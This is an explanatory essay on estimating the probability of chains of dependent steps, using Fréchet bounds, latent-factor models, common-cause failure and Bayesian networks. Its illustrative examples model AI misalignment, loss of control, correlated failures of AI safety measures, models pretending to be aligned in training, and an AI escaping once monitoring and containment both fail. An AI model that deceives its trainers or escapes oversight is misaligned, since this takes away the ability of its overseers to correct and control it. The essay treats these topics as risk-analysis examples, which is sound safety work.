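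Counting the steps works here because all the steps, all the pairs and all the triples are alike. If they differ, the unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of steps happening and not happening. There are 16 combinations for four steps and 64 for six, still a small problem for a computer. The programme also shows when judgements can't all be true. For instance, four steps can't each have probability 0.5 if every pair has a joint probability of only 0.15. Two of the steps happen on average, so the average number of pairs that happen is at least one. If the six pairs are equally likely, each must have a probability of at least one sixth, or about 0.167.

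### When the step probabilities are uncertain too

If the estimator can only give a range for each marginal probability, the lower limit on the total is calculated from the low ends of the ranges and the upper limit from the high ends. For example, if four steps each have a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the total is between 0.40 and 0.95, or between 0.52 and 0.81 if the steps are independent.

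An estimator who knows more than a quantity's range but less than its full distribution can use a probability box, or p-box. A p-box consists of two curves that enclose every cumulative distribution the estimator considers possible. A cumulative distribution gives the chance that the quantity is at or below each value. Probability bounds analysis carries these boxes through a calculation to get a box for the result.

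Many applications of the method assume that the inputs are independent. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, sets out a version in which the dependence can be unknown as well. It has four stages:

1. Cut each input's probability scale into slices, such as the lowest 5% of its distribution, the next 5% and so on. The p-box gives an interval of possible values for each slice.
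2. Combine one slice from each input to make a cell, and do this for every combination.
3. Find the lowest and highest results that the model can produce within each cell.
4. Give each cell a probability, or mass, and add up the masses to get bounds on the distribution of the result.

Only the last stage involves dependence. If the inputs are independent, the mass of a cell is the product of its slices' probabilities. If the analyst can specify a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, the copula gives the masses. If the dependence is unknown, a linear programme finds the lowest and highest results possible when the cell masses in each slice add up to that slice's probability.

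Suppose the traveller's bus and ferry each have an even chance of being reliable, running on 80–95% of days, or unreliable, running on 40–60%. The traveller doesn't know whether a reliable bus tends to go with a reliable ferry. Each service has two slices, reliable and unreliable, which gives four cells. For now, assume the two services fail for unrelated reasons, so the chance that both run is the product of their probabilities.

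| Bus | Ferry | Chance that both run | Mass if independent | Mass with a Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | Mass if unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.16–0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0–0.5 |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.32–0.57 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0–0.5 |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.32–0.57 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0–0.5 |
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.64–0.90 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0–0.5 |

The four unknown masses can't vary separately, because each service has to be reliable half the time. If the first is 0.5, for example, the last must be 0.5 too and the middle two must be zero.

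Assuming independence makes little difference to the average chance of getting across, which is 0.36–0.60 under independence and 0.32–0.63 when the dependence is unknown. It makes a large difference to the probability that the traveller's chance of getting across is better than 60%, which requires both services to be reliable. That probability is 0.25 under independence, 0.33 with the copula, and anywhere from 0 to 0.50 when the dependence is unknown.

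These figures allow only for dependence between the estimates. If wind or some other common cause might stop both services on the same day, the Fréchet bounds for two events must replace the product in each cell, and the average chance of getting across could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.78. The unknown dependence between events widens the range far more here than the unknown dependence between estimates.

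### Iskandar's worked example

The paper's main example is deciding how many animals to test before letting an imported herd through inspection. The uncertain inputs are the infection probability, the cost of an outbreak, and the test's sensitivity and specificity (how often it correctly identifies diseased and healthy animals). The infection probability and outbreak cost have p-boxes, because the analyst knows only a few facts about each, such as a minimum, a maximum and a mean. Sensitivity and specificity have exact distributions. Each of the four inputs has 20 slices, which makes 160,000 cells.

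Iskandar runs eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. The table gives five of them, with losses in millions.

| Infection probability and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Dependence between the two pairs | Range for the median expected loss | Range for the chance that it exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | None | 0.308–2.912 | 0–0.477 |
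| Gaussian copula | Independent | None | 0.308–2.856 | 0–0.464 |
| Unknown | Independent | None | 0.308–3.024 | 0–0.502 |
| Unknown | Unknown | None | 0.308–2.968 | 0–0.500 |
| Independent | Gaussian copula | Unknown | 0.308–3.080 | 0–0.525 |

The lowest median and the lowest chance of exceeding 3 million each stay the same across all eleven scenarios. The highest median varies from 2.856 to 3.080 million, and the highest chance of exceeding 3 million varies from 0.462 to 0.525.

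Changing the dependence assumption moves the upper end by at most 0.22 million. This is small compared with the effect of the vague inputs, which leave a gap of 2.6 million between the lowest and highest medians even when everything is independent. Iskandar describes the effects of dependence as material, which is fair for a decision that depends on the worst case.

Some of that movement also looks like numerical error. Allowing more kinds of dependence can't narrow the true bounds, yet the highest median falls from 3.024 to 2.968 million when sensitivity and specificity go from being independent to having an unknown dependence. No scenario treats all the dependence as unknown at once, so the example doesn't give the full width of the bounds. In a chain whose steps have exact marginal probabilities, by contrast, all the width comes from the unknown dependence.

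The method takes a lot of computation for large models. Twenty inputs with only five slices each would make about 95 trillion cells, and the analyst would have to find the lowest and highest result in each one. Iskandar suggests working with a sample of the cells or replacing the model with a faster approximation, but a chain with half a dozen steps doesn't need either.

### The Reactor Safety Study's single number

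Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted one number instead of a range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. Safety systems in these plants have spare components, so the probability that several fail together can determine how safe the system is, but there was very little data on joint failures.

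The study calculated a low and a high value for the joint probability and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes how this worked for failures that the study considered loosely coupled. The low value was the product of the separate probabilities, as if the failures were independent, and the high value was the smallest of those probabilities. In the paper's example, an operator forgets to reopen two valves after maintenance. If each error has a probability of 0.01, the low value is 0.0001, the high value is 0.01 and the geometric mean is 0.001. The rule assumes that one error never makes the other less likely, because its low value is the product rather than the Fréchet lower limit, which would be zero here. That assumption seems reasonable for one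 operator repeating the same task.

The high value could also come from engineering judgement. In a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing was 10⁻¹². For the high value, the study assumed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all three did, which gave 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of the two values was 10⁻⁹.

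Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the low value absurd and saw no reason to think the true probability was as likely to be near the low value as the high one on a logarithmic scale. The study had assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If it had assumed a normal distribution, it would have taken the ordinary average and got roughly 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times higher.

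This criticism seems right, and the ordinary average is preferable for another reason too. If an engineer thinks that either of two models might be correct, the probability of failure is the average of the models' answers, weighted by how likely each model is to be correct. To get 10⁻⁹ from these two models, the engineer would have to be 99.9% sure that the rods fail independently, and the study gave no grounds for being that sure.

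The geometric mean can still be close to the truth. In the running example it is √(0.0625 × 0.50), or 0.177, and the true value is 0.2056. But it would also be 0.177 if the steps were independent or always happened together, because the rule uses no information about how strongly they depend on each other.

Samanta and Mitra defend the bounds but agree that the choice of a point between them was arbitrary. They think the bounds are plausible for an operator's repeated errors and useful for judging how much joint failures matter compared with random ones. They also note that the rule's underestimate gets worse as the separate failure probabilities get smaller, because the independent value falls so quickly. They propose fitting several distributions between the bounds, comparing the central estimates and reporting the spread as part of the uncertainty. For the two valves, a normal distribution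 gives about 0.005 and a lognormal one 0.001. Reporting both is more honest than reporting one, but the choice of distributions still isn't based on evidence about the operator.

Similar shortcuts remained in use after the study. *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) reports that earthquake safety assessments have long relied on bounds based on the weakest component, or on treating components as fully independent or fully dependent.

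### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

A range of 0 to 0.50 is hard to act on. Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single number when data are scarce, but said the bounds must be reasonably narrow to be useful. Their complaint about the control rods was partly that the low value was too low to be meaningful. Someone deciding whether to fund a safety project may feel that the Fréchet bounds add little to admitting that the probability is unknown.

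The range is wide because the evidence leaves that much open. If the estimator knows only four marginal probabilities, every total in the range is compatible with them, and any formula that gives a narrower answer must add an assumption. That assumption can bias the estimate even as data are added. Zhang and Shields (2018), in *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence*, estimated a property of a glass-fibre composite from its ingredients. Their estimate approached the true value as they added data when they used a flexible model of the dependence, but it remained biased when they assumed independence or an arbitrary Gaussian correlation.

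The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't justify stopping at the Fréchet bounds. Estimators almost always know more than the marginal probabilities, and leaving that knowledge out makes the range wider than the evidence requires. In the running example, the range narrows to 0.10–0.34 if the estimator can defend two further judgements: that every pair of steps has joint probability 0.34, and that no step becomes less likely because others have happened. If that range is still too wide, the estimator needs to learn more about the dependence, because picking the middle of the range or the geometric mean of its endpoints adds no knowledge.

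How much the width of the bounds matters also depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking only when the total is above 60%, the marginal probabilities are enough to rule it out, because the total can't exceed 50%. If it is worth taking whenever the total is above 5%, we also need the assumption that no step becomes less likely when the earlier steps occur. The total is then at least 6.25%, so the precaution is worth taking.

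If the range contains the threshold, the estimator needs a rule for choosing under ambiguity. Iskandar lists three, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a precaution halves the total but adds a loss equal to a 2% chance of the outcome. If the total is between 0.0625 and 0.50, the combined loss is 0.0625–0.50 without the precaution and about 0.05–0.27 with it.

- Interval dominance prefers an option only if its worst case beats the other's best case. These ranges overlap, so it can't choose.
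- Maximality compares the options under each possible form of dependence. The precaution always saves at least 0.031 and costs 0.02, so it wins every time.
- The maximin rule picks the option with the better worst case, which is again the precaution. But it looks only at the upper limit, so it would accept any cost up to 0.25, even if the estimator thought a total near 0.50 barely credible.

Maximality suits this choice best of the three, because the same unknown dependence applies whether or not anyone takes the precaution. Comparing the two ranges as if the dependence could differ between them makes the decision look harder than it is.

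## Model a shared factor that drives several steps

An estimator who can say why steps might happen together can do better than the Fréchet bounds by putting the reason into the calculation, as the four-step example did with a problem that was either hard or easy. An unobserved quantity that shifts the probability of several steps at once is a latent factor. A model with one takes six stages:

1. Name the factor without mentioning the steps. "Alignment is hard" could mean that ten more years of research at the present pace wouldn't produce a reliable method. If it only means "the world in which the steps happen", the model is circular.
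2. Choose the factor's states and give each a probability.
3. Judge every step's probability in each state.
4. Average each step's probabilities over the states and compare the result with the step's marginal probability.
5. Multiply the step probabilities within each state.
6. Average the products, weighting each state by its probability.

For states s, the last two stages amount to

total = Σ P(s) × P(step 1|s) × … × P(step n|s)

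The table applies this to a short probability chain about AI in which alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first AI systems able to do most expert work are misaligned | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2. Developers deploy them widely before anyone has a test that would reveal misalignment | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
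| 3. People would be unable to regain control of misaligned systems after wide deployment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.32 | 0.024 | 0.172 |

Multiplying the averages in the last column gives 0.12, so the shared factor raises the total by a little over 40%.

The comparison in stage 4 often reveals a conflict. Suppose the estimator had put step 3 at 0.5 before thinking about alignment difficulty. The probabilities for the two states average 0.4, so at least one of the numbers has to change. The estimator doesn't have to keep the marginal probability, because people may find it easier to judge a step in one specific situation than across all situations at once. Changing the weights can also create a conflict. If the estimator decides that alignment is 70% likely to be hard and leaves the rest of the table alone, the average for step 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

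### Dependence that the factor leaves behind

Multiplying within a state is correct only if the steps are independent once the estimator knows the state. This property is called conditional independence. For steps A and B and a factor F, it means that

P(A and B | F) = P(A|F) P(B|F)

or, equivalently, that P(B|A,F) = P(B|F).

The four-step example had this property by construction. In a real chain it is an assumption, which an estimator can test one state at a time. Suppose we learn that alignment is easy, and developers have still deployed the systems without a test for misalignment. Would it now be harder to regain control than we thought? Someone might say yes, because a rushed deployment suggests that AI is improving quickly, which would leave little time to react. In that case alignment difficulty doesn't account for all the dependence between steps 2 and 3. The estimator can add another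 factor, or let the probability of step 3 depend directly on step 2 within each state.

With records of similar cases, an analyst can group them by the state of the factor. If two events happen together within a group more often than the product of their frequencies in that group, the factor as modeled does not fully explain their dependence. There may be another shared cause, or the states may be too coarse. For example, if "hard" covers everything from slightly awkward to impossible, the cases in that group will still vary in difficulty.

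Modelling the obvious shared factors can leave much of the dependence between steps unexplained. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the shared errors of ten AI judges, language models that assess other models' answers. Pairs of judges that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. Judges built on different models still had an average correlation of 0.24, so a shared model can't be the whole explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models agree when both are wrong. Accuracy and shared characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation between pairs, depending on the dataset. The rest may be partly chance, but a model that includes only those features and assumes independence otherwise would probably miss some of the dependence.

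### Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. We can add it to the example by assuming that takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that its speed is independent of how hard alignment is. This gives four equally likely combinations. The numbers for these combinations are also illustrative, and averaging them over takeoff speed gives the same values for hard and easy alignment as before.

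| Step | Hard, fast | Hard, slow | Easy, fast | Easy, slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems misaligned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2. Deployed without a test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3. Unable to regain control | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.576 | 0.112 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.188 |

The total rises from 0.172 to 0.188, and more than three quarters of it comes from the combination of hard alignment and fast takeoff. The increase is small because takeoff speed affects only two of the steps. Including takeoff speed does account for the dependence that alignment difficulty left out. If alignment is easy, learning that step 2 has happened now raises the probability of step 3 from 0.30 to 0.40.

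The factors may be correlated. If capabilities improve in sudden jumps, for example, takeoff will be fast, and alignment methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working. Suppose hard alignment with fast takeoff and easy alignment with slow takeoff each have a probability of 0.4, and the two other combinations have 0.1 each. The total then rises to 0.249. The averages for steps 2 and 3 also change, to 0.57 and 0.43, so the estimator has to go back to stage 4 and decide whether to accept them. The new averages don't explain the higher total, because the product of the averages for all the steps is still only 0.12.

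### When a factor makes one step less likely

So far we have assumed that hard alignment makes step 2 more likely, because a test for misalignment is then harder to build. But hard alignment might also cause frightening failures in earlier, weaker systems, which could persuade developers to wait. If alignment were easy, there would be no such failures to alarm developers, and they might not bother with a test.

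Someone who believes this could swap the hard and easy values for step 2. The values become 0.6 for hard and fast, 0.2 for hard and slow, 0.9 for easy and fast, and 0.7 for easy and slow. Their average is still 0.6, so all three marginal probabilities stay the same.

| Effect of hard alignment on step 2 | Difficulty only | Difficulty and takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| More likely, because a test is harder to build | 0.172 | 0.188 |
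| Less likely, because the danger is visible | 0.104 | 0.130 |

With alignment difficulty as the only factor, the total is 0.104, below the 0.12 that independence gives, so the net effect of the dependence is negative even though hard alignment raises the probability of steps 1 and 3. Adding takeoff speed raises the total to 0.130, because a fast takeoff makes steps 2 and 3 more likely together. Positive dependence from one factor can therefore hide negative dependence from another. If we knew that takeoff would be slow, the total would be 0.023, compared with 0.034 from multiplying the average step probabilities for a slow takeoff.

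Both stories about step 2 are plausible, and we can't tell from the marginal probabilities which is right. When an estimator can argue for either direction, the factor may really be two factors. Here, they are how often training fails and how visible the failures are. Frequent failures are much more dangerous when they stay hidden than when people see them early, but a single scale from easy to hard puts both cases in the same state.

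### From two states to a continuum

Most factors have more than two states. Suppose all the steps in a chain share one unknown probability p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any given p the steps are independent, so n of them all happen with probability pⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

so the total is 1/2 after one step, 1/3 after two, 1/4 after three and 1/5 after four. Dividing each total by the one before it gives the conditional probabilities, which are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Each step that happens is evidence that p is high. This is a case of the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow.

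The four-step total of 0.20 is close to the 0.2056 from the two-state example, but the totals differ by a larger factor in longer chains because the conditional probabilities here keep rising towards 1, while those in the two-state example never go above 0.8. After ten steps, the total is 0.091 with the uniform distribution and 0.054 with two states.

A uniform distribution may look like a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about p, but it is a definite claim. It makes p as likely to be above 0.9 as to be between 0.45 and 0.55. The beta distribution is more flexible. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b), and if all the steps share a p drawn from it, the total is

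a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+n−1)/(a+b+n−1)

Each fraction is the conditional probability of one step. We can read a and b as counts of imaginary earlier steps that did and didn't happen, so each real step that happens adds one to a. The larger their total, the less each new step changes the estimate. The uniform distribution is the case where a and b are both 1.

| a and b | Correlation between any two steps | Total for four steps |
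|---|---|---|
| Both very large | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.05 | 0.081 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.143 |
| 1 and 1 (uniform) | 0.33 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.273 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.424 |

In every row, each step has a marginal probability of 0.5, and the correlation between steps is 1/(a + b + 1). When the marginal probabilities are lower, even a weak correlation can make the total many times larger than the product of the marginals. With a = 1 and b = 9, each step has a probability of 0.1 and the correlation is only 0.09, but the four-step total is 0.0014, 14 times that product.

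### Steps with related but different probabilities

The steps in a real chain rarely all have the same probability. A hierarchical model lets their probabilities differ while keeping them linked through the shared factor. The top level is a distribution for that factor. The middle level gives each step its own typical probability, which the factor raises or lowers. The bottom level is whether each step happens.

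Having the factor multiply each step's odds, p/(1 − p), is convenient because the resulting probabilities never exceed 1. Suppose three steps have typical odds of 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4, and the factor is equally likely to triple all the odds or divide them all by three.

| Typical odds of the step | Odds tripled | Odds divided by three | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.923 | 0.571 | 0.747 |
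| 1 to 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.429 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| All three | 0.297 | 0.011 | 0.154 |

The product of the averages is 0.094, so the factor raises the total by about 60%. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.8, but the average for that step is 0.747, because averaging over the factor pulls probabilities towards one half. An estimator who wants a marginal probability of 0.8 has to start from slightly higher odds.

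Each step can also have its own uncertainty, unrelated to the others. For a single chain, this doesn't change the total probability as long as the step's average probability within each state of the factor stays the same. Only the shared factor makes the steps dependent, so the most important number in the model is how strongly that factor changes the odds.

Estimating that number requires repeated cases. If a set of past technology projects recorded the outcome of every stage, an analyst could see whether projects that passed one difficult stage also tended to pass the others. A forecaster's record on batches of related questions could show whether their errors tend to go in the same direction, which is dependence between estimates. A survey of many people's estimates for the same chain is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents who give a high probability to one step may give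 a high probability to another due to their temperament rather than any link between the steps.

For a chain that nobody has been through before, there may be no such data. The model will still run, but the strength of the factor will be whatever the estimator assumed. In the last example, the total is 1.3 times the product of the averages if the factor doubles or halves the odds, 1.6 times if it triples them or divides them by three, and 2.7 times if it multiplies or divides them by ten. With no cases to learn from, a hierarchical model is better than a plain guess only because it makes the guess explicit and applies it consistently to all the steps.

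### Common-cause failure

Engineers have more data, because machines fail often enough for the failures to be counted. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for the same reason, such as a flood or a faulty batch of parts. The simplest way to represent this is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other components. (This β is unrelated to the beta distribution.) According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests this model for calculating how often a safety system will fail when needed.

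Suppose two pumps each fail with probability 0.001, and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.0001, and each pump fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.0009. The probability that both fail is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

or about 1 in 10,000. Independence would give 1 in a million. The Reactor Safety Study's geometric mean would give about 1 in 32,000.

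This is a latent-factor model with two states. If the shared cause is present, both pumps are certain to fail; otherwise, they fail independently. Assuming certain failure is pessimistic about the benefit of extra components. In the model, a third pump barely lowers the probability that every pump fails, because the shared cause disables it too.

A shared factor can also make failure more likely without making it certain. For safety-critical software, engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write the same program, then run all the versions and take a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled the tendency of such programs to fail together. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, their key idea was that some demands on a program are more difficult than others. A demand is a situation the program has to respond to, such as a particular pattern of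 temperatures and pressures in a reactor. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a difficult demand and no chance of failing on an easy one. Each program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and two fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.

The programs have the same separate failure rates as the pumps and the same joint rate for two components, but adding a third has a different effect. Three programs all fail 1 time in 100,000, a tenth of the rate for two, whereas three pumps still fail together about 1 time in 10,000. The separate rates and the joint rate for two components therefore aren't enough to predict the joint rate for three.

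Programmers' mistakes cluster in this way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that failures can't be assumed to be independent, and that the degree of dependence in a particular system is hard to measure. In one of the best-known tests, a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They obtained 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages, kept the 48 that passed a screening test, and ran each on the same million random inputs.

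If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 115 of the inputs, but this happened on 429. That count understates the dependence, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which twenty fail. The voting results show the dependence better. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. If the failures had been independent, the vote should have failed on about 0.3 inputs in the million, because the expected 115 coincidences are spread over 1,128 possible pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.

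Voting was still worthwhile, since 68% of the groups of three had no failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits the idea of difficulty as a latent factor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another experiment with AI-written programs, in which voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

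In nuclear plants, how often components fail together depends on the cause of the failure. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates, made for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, of the share of failure events that involve several components at once. For one type of pump failure, in groups of two pumps, both fail in about 1.1% of events overall, but in 3.5% of those with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. The overall share is the average of the shares for each cause, weighted by how many failures each cause produces. The engineers adjust their estimates to keep this true, which is the same check as stage 4.

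These estimates combine plant records with a prior, a starting distribution based on broader data. Using a separate prior for strainers instead of a generic one for all components makes the initial estimates two to three times as high. Once the engineers add the records for particular strainers, the estimates are only 1.0–1.3 times as high. The estimates depend more on the prior when there are fewer shared failures to record. Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect the lack of failures to make future estimates harder.

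### Whether AI safety measures fail for the same reasons

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several safety measures in the hope that at least one will work. A catastrophe then requires every measure to fail, so each failure is a step in the chain. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

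Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. These include very large or sudden jumps in AI capabilities, systems that learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and systems that behave well in training but badly in new situations. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system share almost all of these failure conditions. These three techniques are easy to adopt, fit into the usual way of training language models, and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The techniques with the fewest failure conditions would be hard to adopt. One is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and answer questions but don't pursue goals.

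The authors call their analysis exploratory, and it lists shared conditions without estimating dependence. They include a condition if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, which could mean 5% or 95%. To calculate a total probability, someone would have to judge how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails under it.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, and that each of the ten measures fails with probability 0.9 if it happens. For each measure to fail 10% of the time overall, it must fail about 5.8% of the time when there is no jump. The probability that all ten fail is then 0.05 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.017, plus a negligible amount from the other 95% of cases. That is about 1 in 57, compared with 1 in 10 billion if the measures failed independently.

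There is more direct evidence on AI systems that check other systems' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independence predicted fewer than one. Half of these shared mistakes came from judges wrongly answering "contradiction", which suggests a common bias. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k equally correlated judges are worth is

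k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. For nine judges it gives 2.2. As more judges join, the result approaches 1/ρ, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were less correlated and worth about 3.5.

These experiments measured mistakes on ordinary grading tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how often alignment techniques would fail together in a far more capable system. They do make independence a poor default assumption. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI audits, so that an audit's grade can account for failures that the auditor shares with the system it audits.

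*SAGE* (2026) proves that adding safety layers can't guarantee a probability of joint failure below the probability of a cause that might defeat them all. In the example with the sudden jump, the guarantee could never be better than 5%, though the estimate was 1.7% because a measure sometimes works even during a jump. Making every measure perfect when there is no jump would barely change that estimate. Halving the chance of a jump would halve the estimate, and so would adding one measure that works half the time during a jump, provided the jump is the only cause of failure it shares with the others.

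## Write conditional probability tables for the steps

A shared factor can leave some of the dependence between steps unexplained, especially if one step affects another directly. A Bayesian network can include both shared factors and direct effects. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain event or quantity and arrows between the nodes. No path of arrows leads back to its starting node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only its marginal probabilities.

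When we leave out an arrow, we assume that once we know a node's parents, learning about the other nodes that come before it doesn't change its probability. The probability of any complete combination of states is then the product of one entry from each table.

### One factor, three steps and an extra arrow

The three-step chain about AI becomes a network if we draw an arrow from alignment difficulty to each step. We can also add an arrow from step 2 to step 3, because systems in wide use are probably harder to shut down than systems that run only inside the company that built them. Step 3 needs new wording because its table now has rows in which nobody deployed the systems widely. The numbers are again illustrative.

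| Node | State of its parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | No parents | 0.50 |
| 1. The systems are misaligned | Hard | 0.80 |
| | Easy | 0.20 |
| 2. Developers deploy them widely without a test for misalignment | Hard | 0.80 |
| | Easy | 0.40 |
| 3. People would be unable to regain control of the systems if they were misaligned | Hard, step 2 happens | 0.55 |
| | Hard, step 2 doesn't happen | 0.30 |
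| | Easy, step 2 happens | 0.45 |
| | Easy, step 2 doesn't happen | 0.20 |

The entries for step 3 still average 0.5 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy, so the extra arrow is the only change. The total is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.176 + 0.018 = 0.194

compared with 0.172 without the arrow and 0.12 from multiplying the marginal probabilities.

We can also use a network to calculate how an observation changes the other probabilities. Suppose we learn that step 1 has happened. Misaligned systems are four times as likely if alignment is hard, so the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Step 2 then has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and step 3 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46.

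| | Before any step | After step 1 | After steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Step 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Multiplying 0.50, 0.72 and 0.54 gives the total again, up to rounding. An estimator would need these conditional probabilities for the chain rule, and the network calculates them from simpler judgements.

Evidence about a later step also changes the probabilities of earlier steps, against the direction of the arrows. If we learned only that people would be unable to regain control, the probability that alignment is hard would rise to 0.625.

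Preventing a step is different from seeing that it hasn't happened. If developers choose to wait for a test, their choice suggests that alignment is easy, so the probability of step 3 falls to 0.225. It falls only to 0.25 if a new law forces them to wait, because their waiting is then not evidence about alignment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalising Bayesian networks and developing do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of interventions such as this law. The calculation for the law is valid only if the arrows represent causes.

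### What a single correlation leaves out

For two steps with known marginal probabilities, a correlation holds as much information as a table, because either one determines how often both steps happen. When a node has two parents, its table can hold more information than the pairwise correlations. In the earlier coin-toss example, every pair of events has a correlation of zero, but the table for "exactly one head" lists a probability of 0 when both tosses are heads.

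Tables can include routes to the outcome that skip a step. Suppose we add a node for catastrophe, with all three steps as its parents. Catastrophe is certain if all three happen. If steps 1 and 3 happen without step 2, its probability is 0.5, because a misaligned system might escape from the company that built it. The probability of steps 1 and 3 without step 2 is 0.036, so this route adds 0.018 to the 0.194 probability that all three steps happen, making the probability of catastrophe 0.212. Carlsmith allowed for such routes by adding a percentage point or two at the end. In a network, each route has its own row in the table, which a critic can dispute.

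An effect can also change direction depending on the circumstances. For example, a serious accident might lower the probability that developers keep deploying a system from 0.6 to 0.2 if a regulator can act, but raise it from 0.6 to 0.7 if none can, because competitors rush to take the market. If the two situations are equally common and accidents are equally likely in both, an accident lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.45 on average. A single correlation would reflect only this average effect and would not show that the direction depends on whether a regulator can act.

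A third case is a threshold effect. Suppose a company has two safeguards against an AI system escaping, monitoring and containment. An escape has probability 0.02 if both safeguards work, 0.05 if only one fails and 0.90 if both fail. Losing one safeguard therefore raises the probability by 0.03 if the other still works and by 0.85 if the other has already failed, so no single number for the strength of the link is right in both situations.

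### How many numbers the tables need

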